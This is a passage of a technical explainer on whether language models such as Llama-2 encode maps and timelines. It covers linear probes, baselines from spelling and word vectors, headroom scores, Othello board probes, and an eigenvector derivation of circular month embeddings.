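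| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.656 | 0.746 |

Larger models scored higher on every list. Scores rose through roughly the first half of each network's layers and then levelled off. The New York scores may be low partly because the list includes individual schools and public housing blocks that rarely appeared in the training data. Gurnee and Tegmark say that their datasets contain many entities the models hadn't learned about, and that they had no good way to identify them.

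The scores have held up when others repeated the analysis. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, got 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for historical figures with Llama-2-7B, and 0.74 and 0.70 with Pythia-2.8B. Garg reran the New York probe on Llama-2-7B and got 0.218. The probe's thousands of weights also make little difference to the main result. When Barenholtz compressed each Llama-2 activation to 300 numbers before fitting the probe, R² on world places fell only from 0.88 to between 0.86 and 0.87.

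Nonlinear probes raised R² by at most about 0.02 and did worse on some lists. In Othello, the large gap between linear and nonlinear probes was a clue that the researchers had chosen the wrong labels. Without such a gap here, latitude, longitude and year seem to be reasonable labels for whatever the probes are reading. This doesn't show that the model holds a map, because a linear probe can construct much of the geography itself.

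Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the text in front of each name. Asking for the information directly ("What is the latitude and longitude of...") or hinting that the place was in New York made little difference. Putting the name in capitals lowered the scores somewhat. Putting ten random tokens in front of it lowered them much more, which surprised the authors. The abstract calls the representations "robust to prompting variations", which is fair for sensible prompts. But gibberish before the question would have little effect on a person asked where Caracas is, and the result suggests that what the probe reads at the last token depends on everything the model has processed up to that point. For headlines, probing the full stop at the end worked better than probing the last word, perhaps because the model summarizes the sentence there.

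### Could the probe supply the geography?

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the most serious objection to their own result. Suppose the activations contain no map, only features equal to 1 or 0, such as "is in France" and "is in Egypt". In the probe's training labels, French places lie at about 47° north and Egyptian ones at about 27°, so the probe can learn 47 as the weight for the first feature and 27 as the weight for the second. Given Lyon, whose latitude is just under 46°, it will predict 47°. The predictions would look like a good map, but the network would have supplied only the country each place is in, and the countries' locations would have come from the probe's training data.

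In Barenholtz's reanalysis, a predictor that is given each place's true country and predicts the average position of that country's training places reaches an R² of about 0.96, higher than the best Llama-2 score. For historical figures, a predictor given the century reaches 1.00 after rounding, because a century is a small part of the nearly 2,800 years that the dates span.

A high R² is compatible with coarse sorting even for the lists with a narrower range of dates. Songs, films and books all date from 1950 onwards, so sorting by century isn't enough to produce a high R², but sorting by decade is. If release dates were spread evenly over seven decades, knowing only the decade would give an R² of 1 − 1/49, or about 0.98.

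To test the objection that the network might only have features such as "is in France", Gurnee and Tegmark used a block hold-out. They removed a whole country, state or period from the probe's training data and then tested the probe on the removed examples. A probe trained without French places could not learn which coordinates go with an "is in France" feature. But if the network had a direction for latitude, the probe could learn it from other countries and apply it to France.

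They scored this test by proximity error, which is the share of all names whose predicted positions fall closer to a given name's true position than its own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5. For world places and the 7B model, the error was 0.071 when the country was in the probe's training data and 0.170 when it wasn't. The second figure is still well below 0.5, so some of what the probe learned carries over to unseen countries. In the plotted predictions, held-out countries landed in roughly the right direction relative to the rest of the world, but in the wrong absolute place.

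Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the probes were extracting features the model had learned, but memorising how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. They called it weak because the model might instead have yes-or-no features that need not follow national borders. If it had features for "is in Europe" and "French is spoken here", a probe trained without any places in France could put them near France's neighbours but in the wrong position, which is close to what Gurnee and Tegmark saw.

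Barenholtz ran a harsher version. He held out each of five continents in turn, and the probes on both language models predicted the missing continent's coordinates worse than its average position would have (R² below zero). With whole blocks of death years held out, R² was 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2. These results conflict with the earlier hold-out less than they seem to, because R² penalizes a continent placed in the right direction but thousands of kilometres off more than proximity error does. A curved map might also fail the continent test, since a linear probe can't follow it over long distances. Still, the simplest reading of the original claim is that the models contain a linear map of the whole world, and that reading fails when a continent is held out.

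However, there is evidence that Llama-2 represents some geography finer than country membership. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear function of a place's country could predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. Within countries, the new probe's predictions still correlated with true latitude at 0.55 and with longitude at 0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The ordinary probe's median error was still about 760 km. For historical figures, the corresponding correlation within centuries was 0.13, which is very little evidence that Llama-2 orders them within a century.

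Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model uses a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which each place is a combination of its nearest reference points at several scales. They expect larger models to add more points and finer scales. They also suggest looking through a model's training history for the moment when separate "is in place X" features form a coherent geometry. If the conjecture is right, whether the model has a map or a set of membership features depends partly on how fine the mesh is and how consistently its points fit together.

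### From "literal world models" to "basic ingredients"

The first version of the paper, from October 2023, made a stronger claim than the published one. Its abstract contrasted superficial statistics with a coherent model of the process that generates the data (a world model) and said that the evidence favoured the latter. It concluded that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". Gurnee's announcement on social media, reproduced in the blog post *Do language models have an internal world model* (2023), described "a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2".

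The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied the same month. He had little doubt about the results but rejected the inference because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". What people write about a city depends partly on where it is, so its rough position should be recoverable from text. Marcus pointed out that researchers had done this in 2009 and 2017 with much simpler methods. He also noted that the paper's map had dozens of cities in the middle of the Atlantic.

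The Atlantic cities are weaker evidence than they look. When the activation leaves a name ambiguous, a probe that minimises squared error predicts an average of the possible locations. If the activation doesn't distinguish Birmingham in England (2° west) from Birmingham in Alabama (87° west), and both are equally likely, the best single prediction for longitude is about 44° west, which is open ocean. That prediction reflects the regression, not a belief the model has. Something similar applies to the computer scientist Ernest Davis's complaint that the decoded longitude runs from −180 to 180 with no sign that it wraps round. Gurnee and Tegmark chose that scale, which puts the neighbouring countries of Fiji and Samoa at opposite ends.

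Davis's other point, which Marcus quotes, is much harder to answer, because decoding alone can't show whether the model uses the map. If the model used the decoded positions to estimate the distance between one of the misplaced cities and a city that the probe places correctly, its answer should contain the same error. Davis bet "very long odds" that it would not, and concluded that in that case the model was not using the map.

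Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that they "barely scratched the surface" of how such representations are learned, recalled or used. In preliminary experiments, their models had trouble with basic questions about spatial and temporal relations unless they could reason in several steps, which made it hard to design a causal test. But Gurnee and Tegmark describe individual neurons that respond to location or date as very strong evidence that the model uses these features, a much stronger claim than they make about the probes.

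The version they presented at ICLR in 2024 is more careful. In the abstract, they now contrast superficial statistics with "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world", write that "further investigation is needed", and say the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". In the discussion, they say they conjecture, but do not show, that these ingredients underlie a fuller causal model that the network uses for prediction. The probe scores did not change between versions, but the claim based on them did, and the published wording is about as strong as the decoding results can support.

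### Newer models

The figures above describe models of the generation of Llama-2, which Meta released in July 2023, and not the models of 2026. Later work on the same datasets has mostly used the same models. Barenholtz and Garg both used Llama-2-7B, as did *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026). That paper used 29,503 of the songs, films and books and 17,381 of the American places, and looked for smooth curves and surfaces in the activations instead of a single straight axis for each quantity.

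Studies of newer models have mostly examined related questions. *The Other Mind* (2025) probed Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models for the distance between two years written as numbers. The smaller Llama models mainly encoded a logarithmic distance, and the larger ones also encoded a distance measured from a reference year. In the later layers of several of the larger models, the probes also detected how many characters differed between the two strings. Probes for dates therefore need to separate distance in time from difference in spelling, since 1999 and 2000 are adjacent years but differ in every digit. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) decoded the positions of objects in scenes whose layout was described in the input text. This task is closer to tracking an Othello board from a list of moves than to recalling the location of a city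 such as Caracas.

*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions* (2025) trained models on descriptions of how nearby places relate to one another. Nonlinear probes improved on linear ones by much more than Gurnee and Tegmark had found with Llama-2, raising R² from about 0.68 to 0.99 in one comparison. The small gain on Llama-2 may therefore not hold for every model that learns about places from text, although the paper suggests that part of the difference may come from how it fed pairs of places to the probe.

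In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a hold-out test on 2026 models. They asked gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B to describe the surroundings of a location in Los Angeles or London, and compared the answers with Airbnb listings. Before further training, two of the three models did worse than descriptions drawn at random from the training set, and the third did only slightly better. They then trained the models on listings from some parts of each city and tested them on other parts.

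Coordinates written as text worked best for locations the models had seen. Encoding the location as a continuous vector, built so that nearby places get similar vectors, worked better for the withheld districts. Probes of the hidden layers gave results consistent with a spatially organised representation, but the researchers had supplied some of the spatial structure themselves. The experiment is better evidence of how to teach a model geography than of what a model learns from next-token prediction alone.

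Behavioural tests show that a language model can identify countries accurately and still have very patchy knowledge of the places within them. *GPSBench* (2026) asked 14 models to match coordinates to places. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the country 96.5% of the time and the city 23.0% of the time; GPT-5.1 scored 81.1% and 12.9%. Adding noise to the coordinates changed accuracy little, so the models were probably not just recalling memorised digits. However, naming one city among thousands is harder than naming a country, and the benchmark goes from coordinates to places, while the probes go from places to coordinates.

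Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, did without a trained probe. They used commercial models from OpenAI, Google and others that turn a whole text into one vector. To build a time axis, they subtracted the vectors of some texts at one end of the period from those of texts at the other. They then ranked the remaining texts by the cosine of the angle between each text's vector and this axis. The method recovered a meaningful chronological order for State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019.

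The method fits no weights, so it is much less open to the objection raised against the Llama-2 probes, that they could memorise where each country or decade belongs. But speeches from the same years mention the same wars, crises and politicians, so their vectors could line up by date because of shared vocabulary. Sebastian Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time*, had already called Gurnee and Tegmark's finding largely unsurprising for a related reason, that much older and smaller models also encode geography. He recommended running those models on the same tasks to see how much the large ones add.

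## What can be predicted without the model

Ruder advises running older and smaller models on the same names, which would provide a baseline. If a much simpler predictor, built without the network, does as well as a probe on the same examples, the probe's score gives no reason to think that the network has added anything. The network may still hold a map, because a baseline shows only how much of the score can be achieved without the network.

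How much one learns from a baseline depends on the information it uses. The spelling of "Caracas" gives a predictor almost no information about the city, so a network that beats a spelling-only baseline must have learned something about the city from its training text. Word vectors computed from billions of words already contain much of the information in that text, so a predictor that uses them is harder to beat. Barenholtz and Garg chose these different kinds of baseline, which explains most of the apparent disagreement between them.

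### Random labels

Control tasks test how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. In the best-known one, from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each English word one of 45 parts of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. On the true labels, a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer were almost equally accurate (97.2% and 97.3%). On the random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the nonlinear one 92.8%, so the hidden layer greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise but barely improved its accuracy on the true labels. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the random-label score to 80.6% and barely reduced accuracy on the true labels.

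The control score also depends on the activations, however. A probe memorises random labels more easily when the activations make it easy to identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

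Random labels show whether a probe is memorising, but not whether a simpler input would predict the true labels as well. To test that, researchers must first identify the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying one of a model's hidden states into another run will succeed. Success depends partly on how far along the model's written reasoning the state comes from, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The study therefore shuffled the true labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control.

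For place names, the obvious shortcut is that names and the words around them already say a lot about location.

### Maps from newspapers and word vectors

Marcus had objected that much simpler methods could already place cities roughly on a map. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, did this for 50 of the largest American cities using only newspaper text. They took samples of three to five million words each from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* of the mid-1990s. For each newspaper, they counted how often every word occurred in every paragraph, compressed the counts into a vector of 300 numbers per word, and measured how similar the vectors were for each pair of cities. They then used multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, to arrange the cities on a plane so that cities with similar vectors lay close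 together.

The positions on this plane correlated with the true ones at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. These are modest correlations from a small amount of text. But the procedure uses no true coordinates to build the map, so the objection that the probe learns its geography from the training labels doesn't apply. For the same reason, the map has no orientation. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the method couldn't tell latitude from longitude, or a correct map from one with north and south reversed.

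Later researchers applied similar methods to fiction. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) call the general ability to recover maps from text surprising, because models built from word statistics have no perceptual contact with the places.

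*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) made the most important comparison for the Llama-2 result. The study put the names of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants into short sentences such as "He lives in X". It trained probes to predict the cities' coordinates from the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and also from Word2Vec's static word vectors.

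Word2Vec had the lowest average error with a nonlinear probe, 2,612 km, against 3,315 km for the larger BERT model and 4,613 km for GPT-2. With a linear probe, the larger BERT did best (3,077 km) and Word2Vec came second (3,447 km). Probes trained on shuffled coordinates had errors of roughly 7,000 to 8,000 km, so all the models encoded some geographic information, but only enough to place a location on roughly the right continent. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the contextual models did not do significantly better than Word2Vec.

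Their comparison favours Word2Vec in one respect, because its vectors came from at least 100 billion words of news, whereas BERT trained on about 3.3 billion words. The comparison therefore shows only that these networks had learned no more about geography from their text than a simpler method had learned from far more text. Processing words in context could still be useful for geography. Barenholtz reports that Gurnee and Tegmark cited the study but criticised it as limited to a few hundred cities and to small models. The models were small, but the study covered thousands of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static vectors on their own lists.

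### Places and dates from static vectors

Barenholtz ran that missing test. He used the world places and historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's release and kept their training and test split, but replaced Llama-2's activation for each name with the average of the static vectors of its words. Reading railway station, for instance, would become the average of the vectors for "reading", "railway" and "station". No network processes the name, word order is lost, and the vector for "reading" reflects text about books much more than text about the town.

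He tried three sets of 300-dimensional word vectors. For coordinates, GloVe reached an R² of 0.50, Word2Vec 0.56 and fastText 0.59. For year of death, they reached 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B gets about 0.88 and 0.78 on the same lists, so averaged word vectors reach more than half of the network's score but remain clearly below it.

Part of that lead comes from knowing which place or person a name refers to. An averaged vector is the same for every Birmingham, so Barenholtz added entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec. Each Wikipedia article has one fixed vector, trained to predict both the words around links to the article and which other articles it is linked with. Entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and the table gives R² on those names only. For the language models and averaged vectors, fitting used all the training names, and the test names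 differ by a handful from those used for the entity vectors.

| Representation | Latitude, longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.53 |
| fastText, averaged over the name | 0.59, 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Entity vector | 0.79 (both) | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.82 |

Entity vectors, which involve no processing of context, do as well as Pythia on places and nearly as well as Llama-2 on dates. For places, R² understates the gap between the entity vectors and Llama-2, because it depends on squared errors and a few very large errors weigh heavily in it. The median error, which describes the typical place, is 758 km for Llama-2 and about three times as large, 2,448 km, for the entity vectors.

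The entity vectors also have an unfair advantage, as Barenholtz acknowledges. He picks the vector for the right Birmingham, whereas Llama-2 has to infer which one is meant from the name. The vectors and the lists of names also both come from Wikipedia. He therefore calls the result an existence proof that fixed associations can reproduce most of the probe's performance once the right place or person is supplied. But his baselines are weak in another respect, because averaging ignores word order and gives each word a single vector for all its senses. A better model of word associations might close more of the gap.

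Most of the rise in probe scores through the early layers, which Gurnee and Tegmark had pointed to, comes from the network's processing of names in context. Barenholtz attributes part of it to how names are split into tokens. In Pythia's vocabulary 97% of the names consist of several tokens, typically three. Before the first layer, the activation at the last token reflects only the final fragment, and later layers have to combine the fragments. But averaging the input vectors of all the fragments didn't close the gap between the input vectors and later layers.

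Barenholtz ran the same kind of test on two claims about inner states. In one of them, researchers had asked a model for stories about a character's emotion that never named the emotion, so that a probe couldn't rely on the word. Those stories weren't public, so he used a replication of them. Averaged word vectors still picked the right emotion out of twelve in 41% to 51% of cases, against about 8% for guessing. A story about grief uses words associated with grief even when the word itself is left out, and a place name likewise keeps its associated words when the country is left out.

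### Countries, centuries and missing continents

To examine what kind of knowledge lets both fixed associations and a language model score well, Barenholtz used the predictor described earlier that is given only each place's true country, which he calls an oracle. Its R² of about 0.96 means that about 96% of the variation in coordinates is between countries, so perfect knowledge of where places lie within their countries could add only about 0.04 to the score.

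If a model encodes a map, probes should predict positions within a country better than an oracle that knows only the country's average position, but their within-country predictions are weak. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and true positions, then correlated the remainders. The correlations were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude with Llama-2, and 0.20 and 0.12 with Pythia. For dates within centuries, the correlations were 0.12 with Llama-2, 0.10 with Pythia, and 0.05 with GloVe and Word2Vec.

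But the ordinary probe probably understates the information in the activations. Because so much of the variation is between countries, the regression uses its weights to separate countries. This would explain why the correlations for Llama-2 rose to 0.55 and 0.53 when Barenholtz removed country membership from the activations. He then removed whatever the static vectors could predict beyond the country, and the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing the same share of variance at random left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Word associations therefore account for some of Llama-2's finer geography, but not most of it. For historical figures, the same step cut the correlation from 0.13 to 0.03, so little remains beyond what GloVe vectors can predict.

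Barenholtz also ran the static vectors through the test that leaves one continent or period at a time out of the probe's training data. The table compares R² for names from groups included in training with R² for names from the omitted group.

| | GloVe | Word2Vec | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude, random split | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Latitude, continent held out | −0.52 | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.22 |
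| Longitude, random split | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Longitude, continent held out | −0.89 | −0.94 | −0.74 | −0.64 |
| Year of death, random split | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Year of death, period held out | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

These R² values pool the predictions for all the missing groups, so a score of zero corresponds to always predicting the average position of all the places. The statement above that it corresponds to the average position of the missing continent is incorrect. For places, every representation scored below zero, though the language models scored higher than the static vectors.

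With the Americas missing, the median longitude error was between 142 and 153 degrees for all four. The Americas lie far to the west of nearly every place in the probe's training data, so it had to extrapolate. The dates allow an easier test, because the three middle periods have training data on both sides. For those, Llama-2's median errors were between 97 and 133 years, close to its 101 years with nothing missing. GloVe's errors for the same periods, 156 to 183 years, were also close to its usual 174. So although Llama-2's results look like an imprecise timeline, word associations can also interpolate across a gap of two centuries, only less accurately.

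The first version of the paper made a broader case from smaller datasets, including one of 272 cities. It compared its scores with Gurnee and Tegmark's although the places weren't the same, which Barenholtz acknowledged at the time. In the October 2026 version he dropped the 272 cities, ran static vectors and both language models on the original lists, and added the entity vectors and the two cases about inner states. He also states that all the probes now fit a constant term, which suggests that some earlier ones didn't.

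Removing vocabulary had a smaller effect in the newer version. In the first version, removing the directions that carry vocabulary such as country names and climate words cut R² for latitude from 0.71 to 0.27. On the 33,500 released places with a GloVe vector, removing the country names lowered R² the most, by about 0.1 from 0.47. Both versions conclude that a successful linear probe can't by itself show that a model has gone beyond word associations. The newer version supports this much better because its comparison uses the same names and the same probes.

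### Floor and headroom

Garg turned the idea of a baseline into a score. The floor F is what a simple description of the input already predicts, without the network. The ceiling C is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them, C − F, is the headroom, the only range in which a probe can show that the network adds something. If the probe scores S, the share of the headroom that it recovers is

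U = (S − F) / (C − F).

A value of 1 means that the probe recovers everything the simple description misses, 0 means that it adds nothing, and a negative value means that it does worse than the simple description. For world places, Garg described each name only by counting its sequences of two to four letters, and a predictor trained on those counts reached 0.61. The probe on Llama-2-70B scored 0.911. With the ceiling at 1, the share is

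U = (0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.301 / 0.39 ≈ 0.77.

The raw score can mislead, as it did in an experiment where Garg could calculate the floor and the ceiling exactly. Small transformers learned to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, and a probe looked for a quantity that they needed in order to weight the studies properly. When the data became noisier, the ceiling for this quantity fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's raw score must have dropped from about 0.64 to about 0.39, because the noisier data contained less information about the quantity. Its share of the headroom went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the drop in the raw score doesn't show that the networks represented the quantity less well.

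The table applies the method to all six of Gurnee and Tegmark's lists.

| Dataset | Floor from spelling | Llama-2, 7B and 70B | Share of headroom, 7B and 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.70, 0.77 |
| United States places | 0.46 | 0.80, 0.86 | 0.63, 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.36 | −0.17, 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79, 0.83 | 0.46, 0.58 |
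| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79, 0.89 | 0.75, 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56, 0.75 | 0.21, 0.54 |

A predictor can estimate latitude from the letters in a name because it learns from tens of thousands of names with known positions. The lists contain phrases such as "Iowa's Dallas County", which include the state, and a name that ends in "railway station" is quite likely to be British. On world places and historical figures, letter counts gave better predictions than averaged word vectors, which reached at most 0.59 and 0.57. The comparison is loose, since Garg also tried nonlinear predictors and Barenholtz left out names without a known word. Still, some of what the word vectors recovered may be only the language a name is in.

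Compared with the floor, the New York results are not evidence of a world model. The larger model's 0.36 is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37), and the smaller model's 0.22 is below it. Street numbers and borough names in the strings predict a location in the city as well as the activations do. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might be forming a model of the city, but a larger model may also just be better at using those cues.

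For songs, films and books, by contrast, the floor is only 0.16, perhaps because no artist's works appear in both the training and the test data, so spelling cues learned from one artist's titles don't help with another's. Most of the probe's score on these must come from something other than the letters.

### The Othello board without flips

Othello is a cleaner case because the moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. Garg built three floors from increasingly rich summaries of the game, none of which computes which discs a move flips. The simplest uses only the move number and the tile's position. The next adds the tiles played in the last few moves. The richest also includes whether anyone has played on the tile, which player did, and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. Garg then trained new probes on Li and colleagues'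 network. The table gives the share of the headroom that each probe recovers.

| What the floor knows | Floor accuracy, absolute and relative labels | Linear probe, absolute | Nonlinear probe, absolute | Linear probe, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Also recent moves | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80, 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

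The linear probe on absolute labels (black, white or empty) was right on 74% of tiles, while a predictor that never flips a disc was right on 80%. The roughly 75% accuracy that linear probes reached with these labels is therefore no evidence that the network tracks the colours of the discs. The linear probe on labels relative to the player to move was right on 99% of tiles, closing 92% of the gap between the best-informed predictor that doesn't use the model and perfect accuracy.

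Both scores come from the same network, so the share of the headroom depends on the probe and the labels as much as on the network. A negative value for one pair of probe and labels can't be used to predict the value for another pair.

The 45% share for the nonlinear probe makes the first Othello probes look weaker than they were. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per tile, fewer than Li and colleagues did, and got an accuracy of 89%. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probes were right on 98.3% of tiles, and using that figure in the formula raises the share to over 90%. Garg does describe the probe accuracies as lower bounds.

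The relative result is strong because the floor leaves out flips, the step that makes Othello hard. The predictor is already given each disc's position and who placed it, so anything the probe adds must reflect flips. It need not reflect an exact simulation of them, because rough rules about which discs tend to have changed sides would also beat this floor. Garg notes that a floor with such rules built in would be higher and would lower the share.

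### Which floor to choose

Garg concludes that the text of the names can't explain the world-scale coordinates, and Barenholtz concludes that decoding alone can't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations. To show how these conclusions fit together, the table applies Garg's formula to Llama-2-7B's score on world places, using several of the baselines described so far. The first share is Garg's own, and the others are calculated from Barenholtz's figures with the same formula.

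| What the baseline knows about a place | Floor | Llama-2-7B | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters of its name | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Averaged fastText vectors for the words in its name | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| The static vector of the correct place | 0.79 | 0.90 | about 0.5 |
| Its true country | 0.96 | 0.88 | −2 |

A probe trained on letter counts has no knowledge of the world beyond its own training labels. Llama-2 scores much higher, so it must have learned geographic information from its training text, as Garg claims. The comparison doesn't show what form that information takes. An entity vector, which is a fixed record of the words and articles that go with a place, also holds information from text, and it gets most of the way to Llama-2's score. The activations can therefore contain a lot of real geography, as Garg finds, but Barenholtz argues that the score leaves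 open whether that geography is arranged as a map. He says explicitly that his results don't show that language models lack internal models of the world.

The last row is the least fair to Llama-2, which was not given the country. It shows that even a perfect probe could hardly beat a list of countries on this measure, so world-scale R² is the wrong test for a map. The finer ordering within countries is a better test. Llama-2 has some information about this ordering that averaged word vectors lack, although Barenholtz tested only the 7-billion-parameter version, and larger models may have more.

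The choice of floor also affects whether a test is fair, and Garg and Barenholtz both ask researchers to make that choice openly. Garg recommends stating the floor and the ceiling before looking at any probe score, and reporting several floors where no single one is obviously right. Barenholtz wants every decoding result reported with the score of static vectors on the same items, and suggests tests where the property conflicts with the words, such as a text that puts a place somewhere its name and neighbours would not suggest. Garg's figures have errors in both directions, since setting the ceiling at 1 lowers the shares and a better reading of the spelling would raise the floors, so the large differences between the figures matter more than their exact values.

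Neither paper names a journal or conference that has accepted it, so both count as preprints without peer review. Garg's paper dates only from 6 October 2026. It discloses that coding agents helped write the analysis code and reports that the code's outputs were checked against the experiments. Louwerse and Zwaan's older finding has firmer standing because it appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cognitive Science*.

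## Why word statistics contain a map and a timeline

Averaged word vectors predict about half of the variance in places' coordinates and in people's years of death, although nobody trained them to do so. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations*. They start from the fact that the closer two months, years or places are to each other, the more often writers mention them together. They prove that in simple word-vector models this pattern arranges months in a circle, years along a curve and places on a curved sheet, and that a linear probe can read positions from these shapes.

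### From counts to vectors

Take a large body of text and count how often each pair of words occurs close together. Karkada and colleagues count pairs up to 16 words apart and give closer pairs more weight. The co-occurrence probability P_ij is the share of all these pairs that consist of words i and j, and P_i is the frequency of word i on its own. If words were scattered at random, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix is a table with one row and one column per word, and its entries measure the departure from that random case:

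M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

An entry is 0 when two words appear together as often as they would by chance, and it always lies between −2 and 2. A pair that appears together three times as often as it would by chance gets (3 − 1)/2 = 1. This is close to the logarithm of the ratio, which for 3 is about 1.1. Levy and Goldberg connected Word2Vec to the logarithmic version of this table in 2014, according to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025).

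Word2Vec adjusts its vectors until words that often occur together have similar ones. Karkada and others had shown in 2025 that this training is approximately the same as choosing vectors W whose dot products come as close as possible to the table, that is, minimising ‖WWᵀ − M‖². (The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the results.)

The solution uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers, one per word, that M only rescales: multiplying M by the list gives the same list times a constant, the eigenvalue. If φ_k is the eigenvector with the k-th largest eigenvalue λ_k, scaled to length 1, then the k-th number in the vector for word i is

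w_ik = √λ_k × φ_k(i).

Training may also rotate all the vectors together, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. The eigenvectors of the months' part of the table therefore give the shape that the twelve months make, provided that the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the table.

### From distance to waves

The theory's main assumption is that an entry M_ij depends only on the distance d between words i and j in time or space, so M_ij = C(d), where C is a single function for the whole family of words. For example, January and February should appear together about as often as November and December.

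Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked this on text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. They replaced the entry for each pair of months with the average for all pairs equally far apart. These averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the original entries.

Now number the months m = 0 to 11 and multiply the table by the wave cos(2πkm/12), which completes k cycles in a year. The result for month j is a sum over all months, and one can label each of them by its distance a from month j:

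Σ_a C(a) cos(2πk(j + a)/12).

The rule for the cosine of a sum splits this into two parts:

cos(2πkj/12) × Σ_a C(a) cos(2πka/12) − sin(2πkj/12) × Σ_a C(a) sin(2πka/12).

The second part is zero because C(a) = C(−a) while the sine changes sign, so the terms for a months forward and a months back cancel. This leaves the original wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_k = Σ_a C(a) cos(2πka/12). The same steps show that the sine wave is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

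For most values of k, the table therefore has a pair of eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue, one a cosine and the other a sine. Plotting one against the other gives a circle. When co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so the most prominent feature of the month vectors is a circle that goes round once a year.

### Four seasons by hand

The calculation is small enough to do in full for the four seasons. The numbers here are invented for illustration and don't come from any corpus. Suppose that the entries are 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones:

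```
            winter  spring  summer  autumn
   winter     1.0     0.2    −0.4     0.2
   spring     0.2     1.0     0.2    −0.4
   summer    −0.4     0.2     1.0     0.2
   autumn     0.2    −0.4     0.2     1.0
```

Each row lists the same four numbers, moved one place along. The table has four eigenvectors:

| Eigenvector (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0 |
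| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |

The first eigenvector adds the same number to every season's vector, so subtracting the average vector, a step called centring, removes it. The next two have equal eigenvalues. After scaling, they put winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

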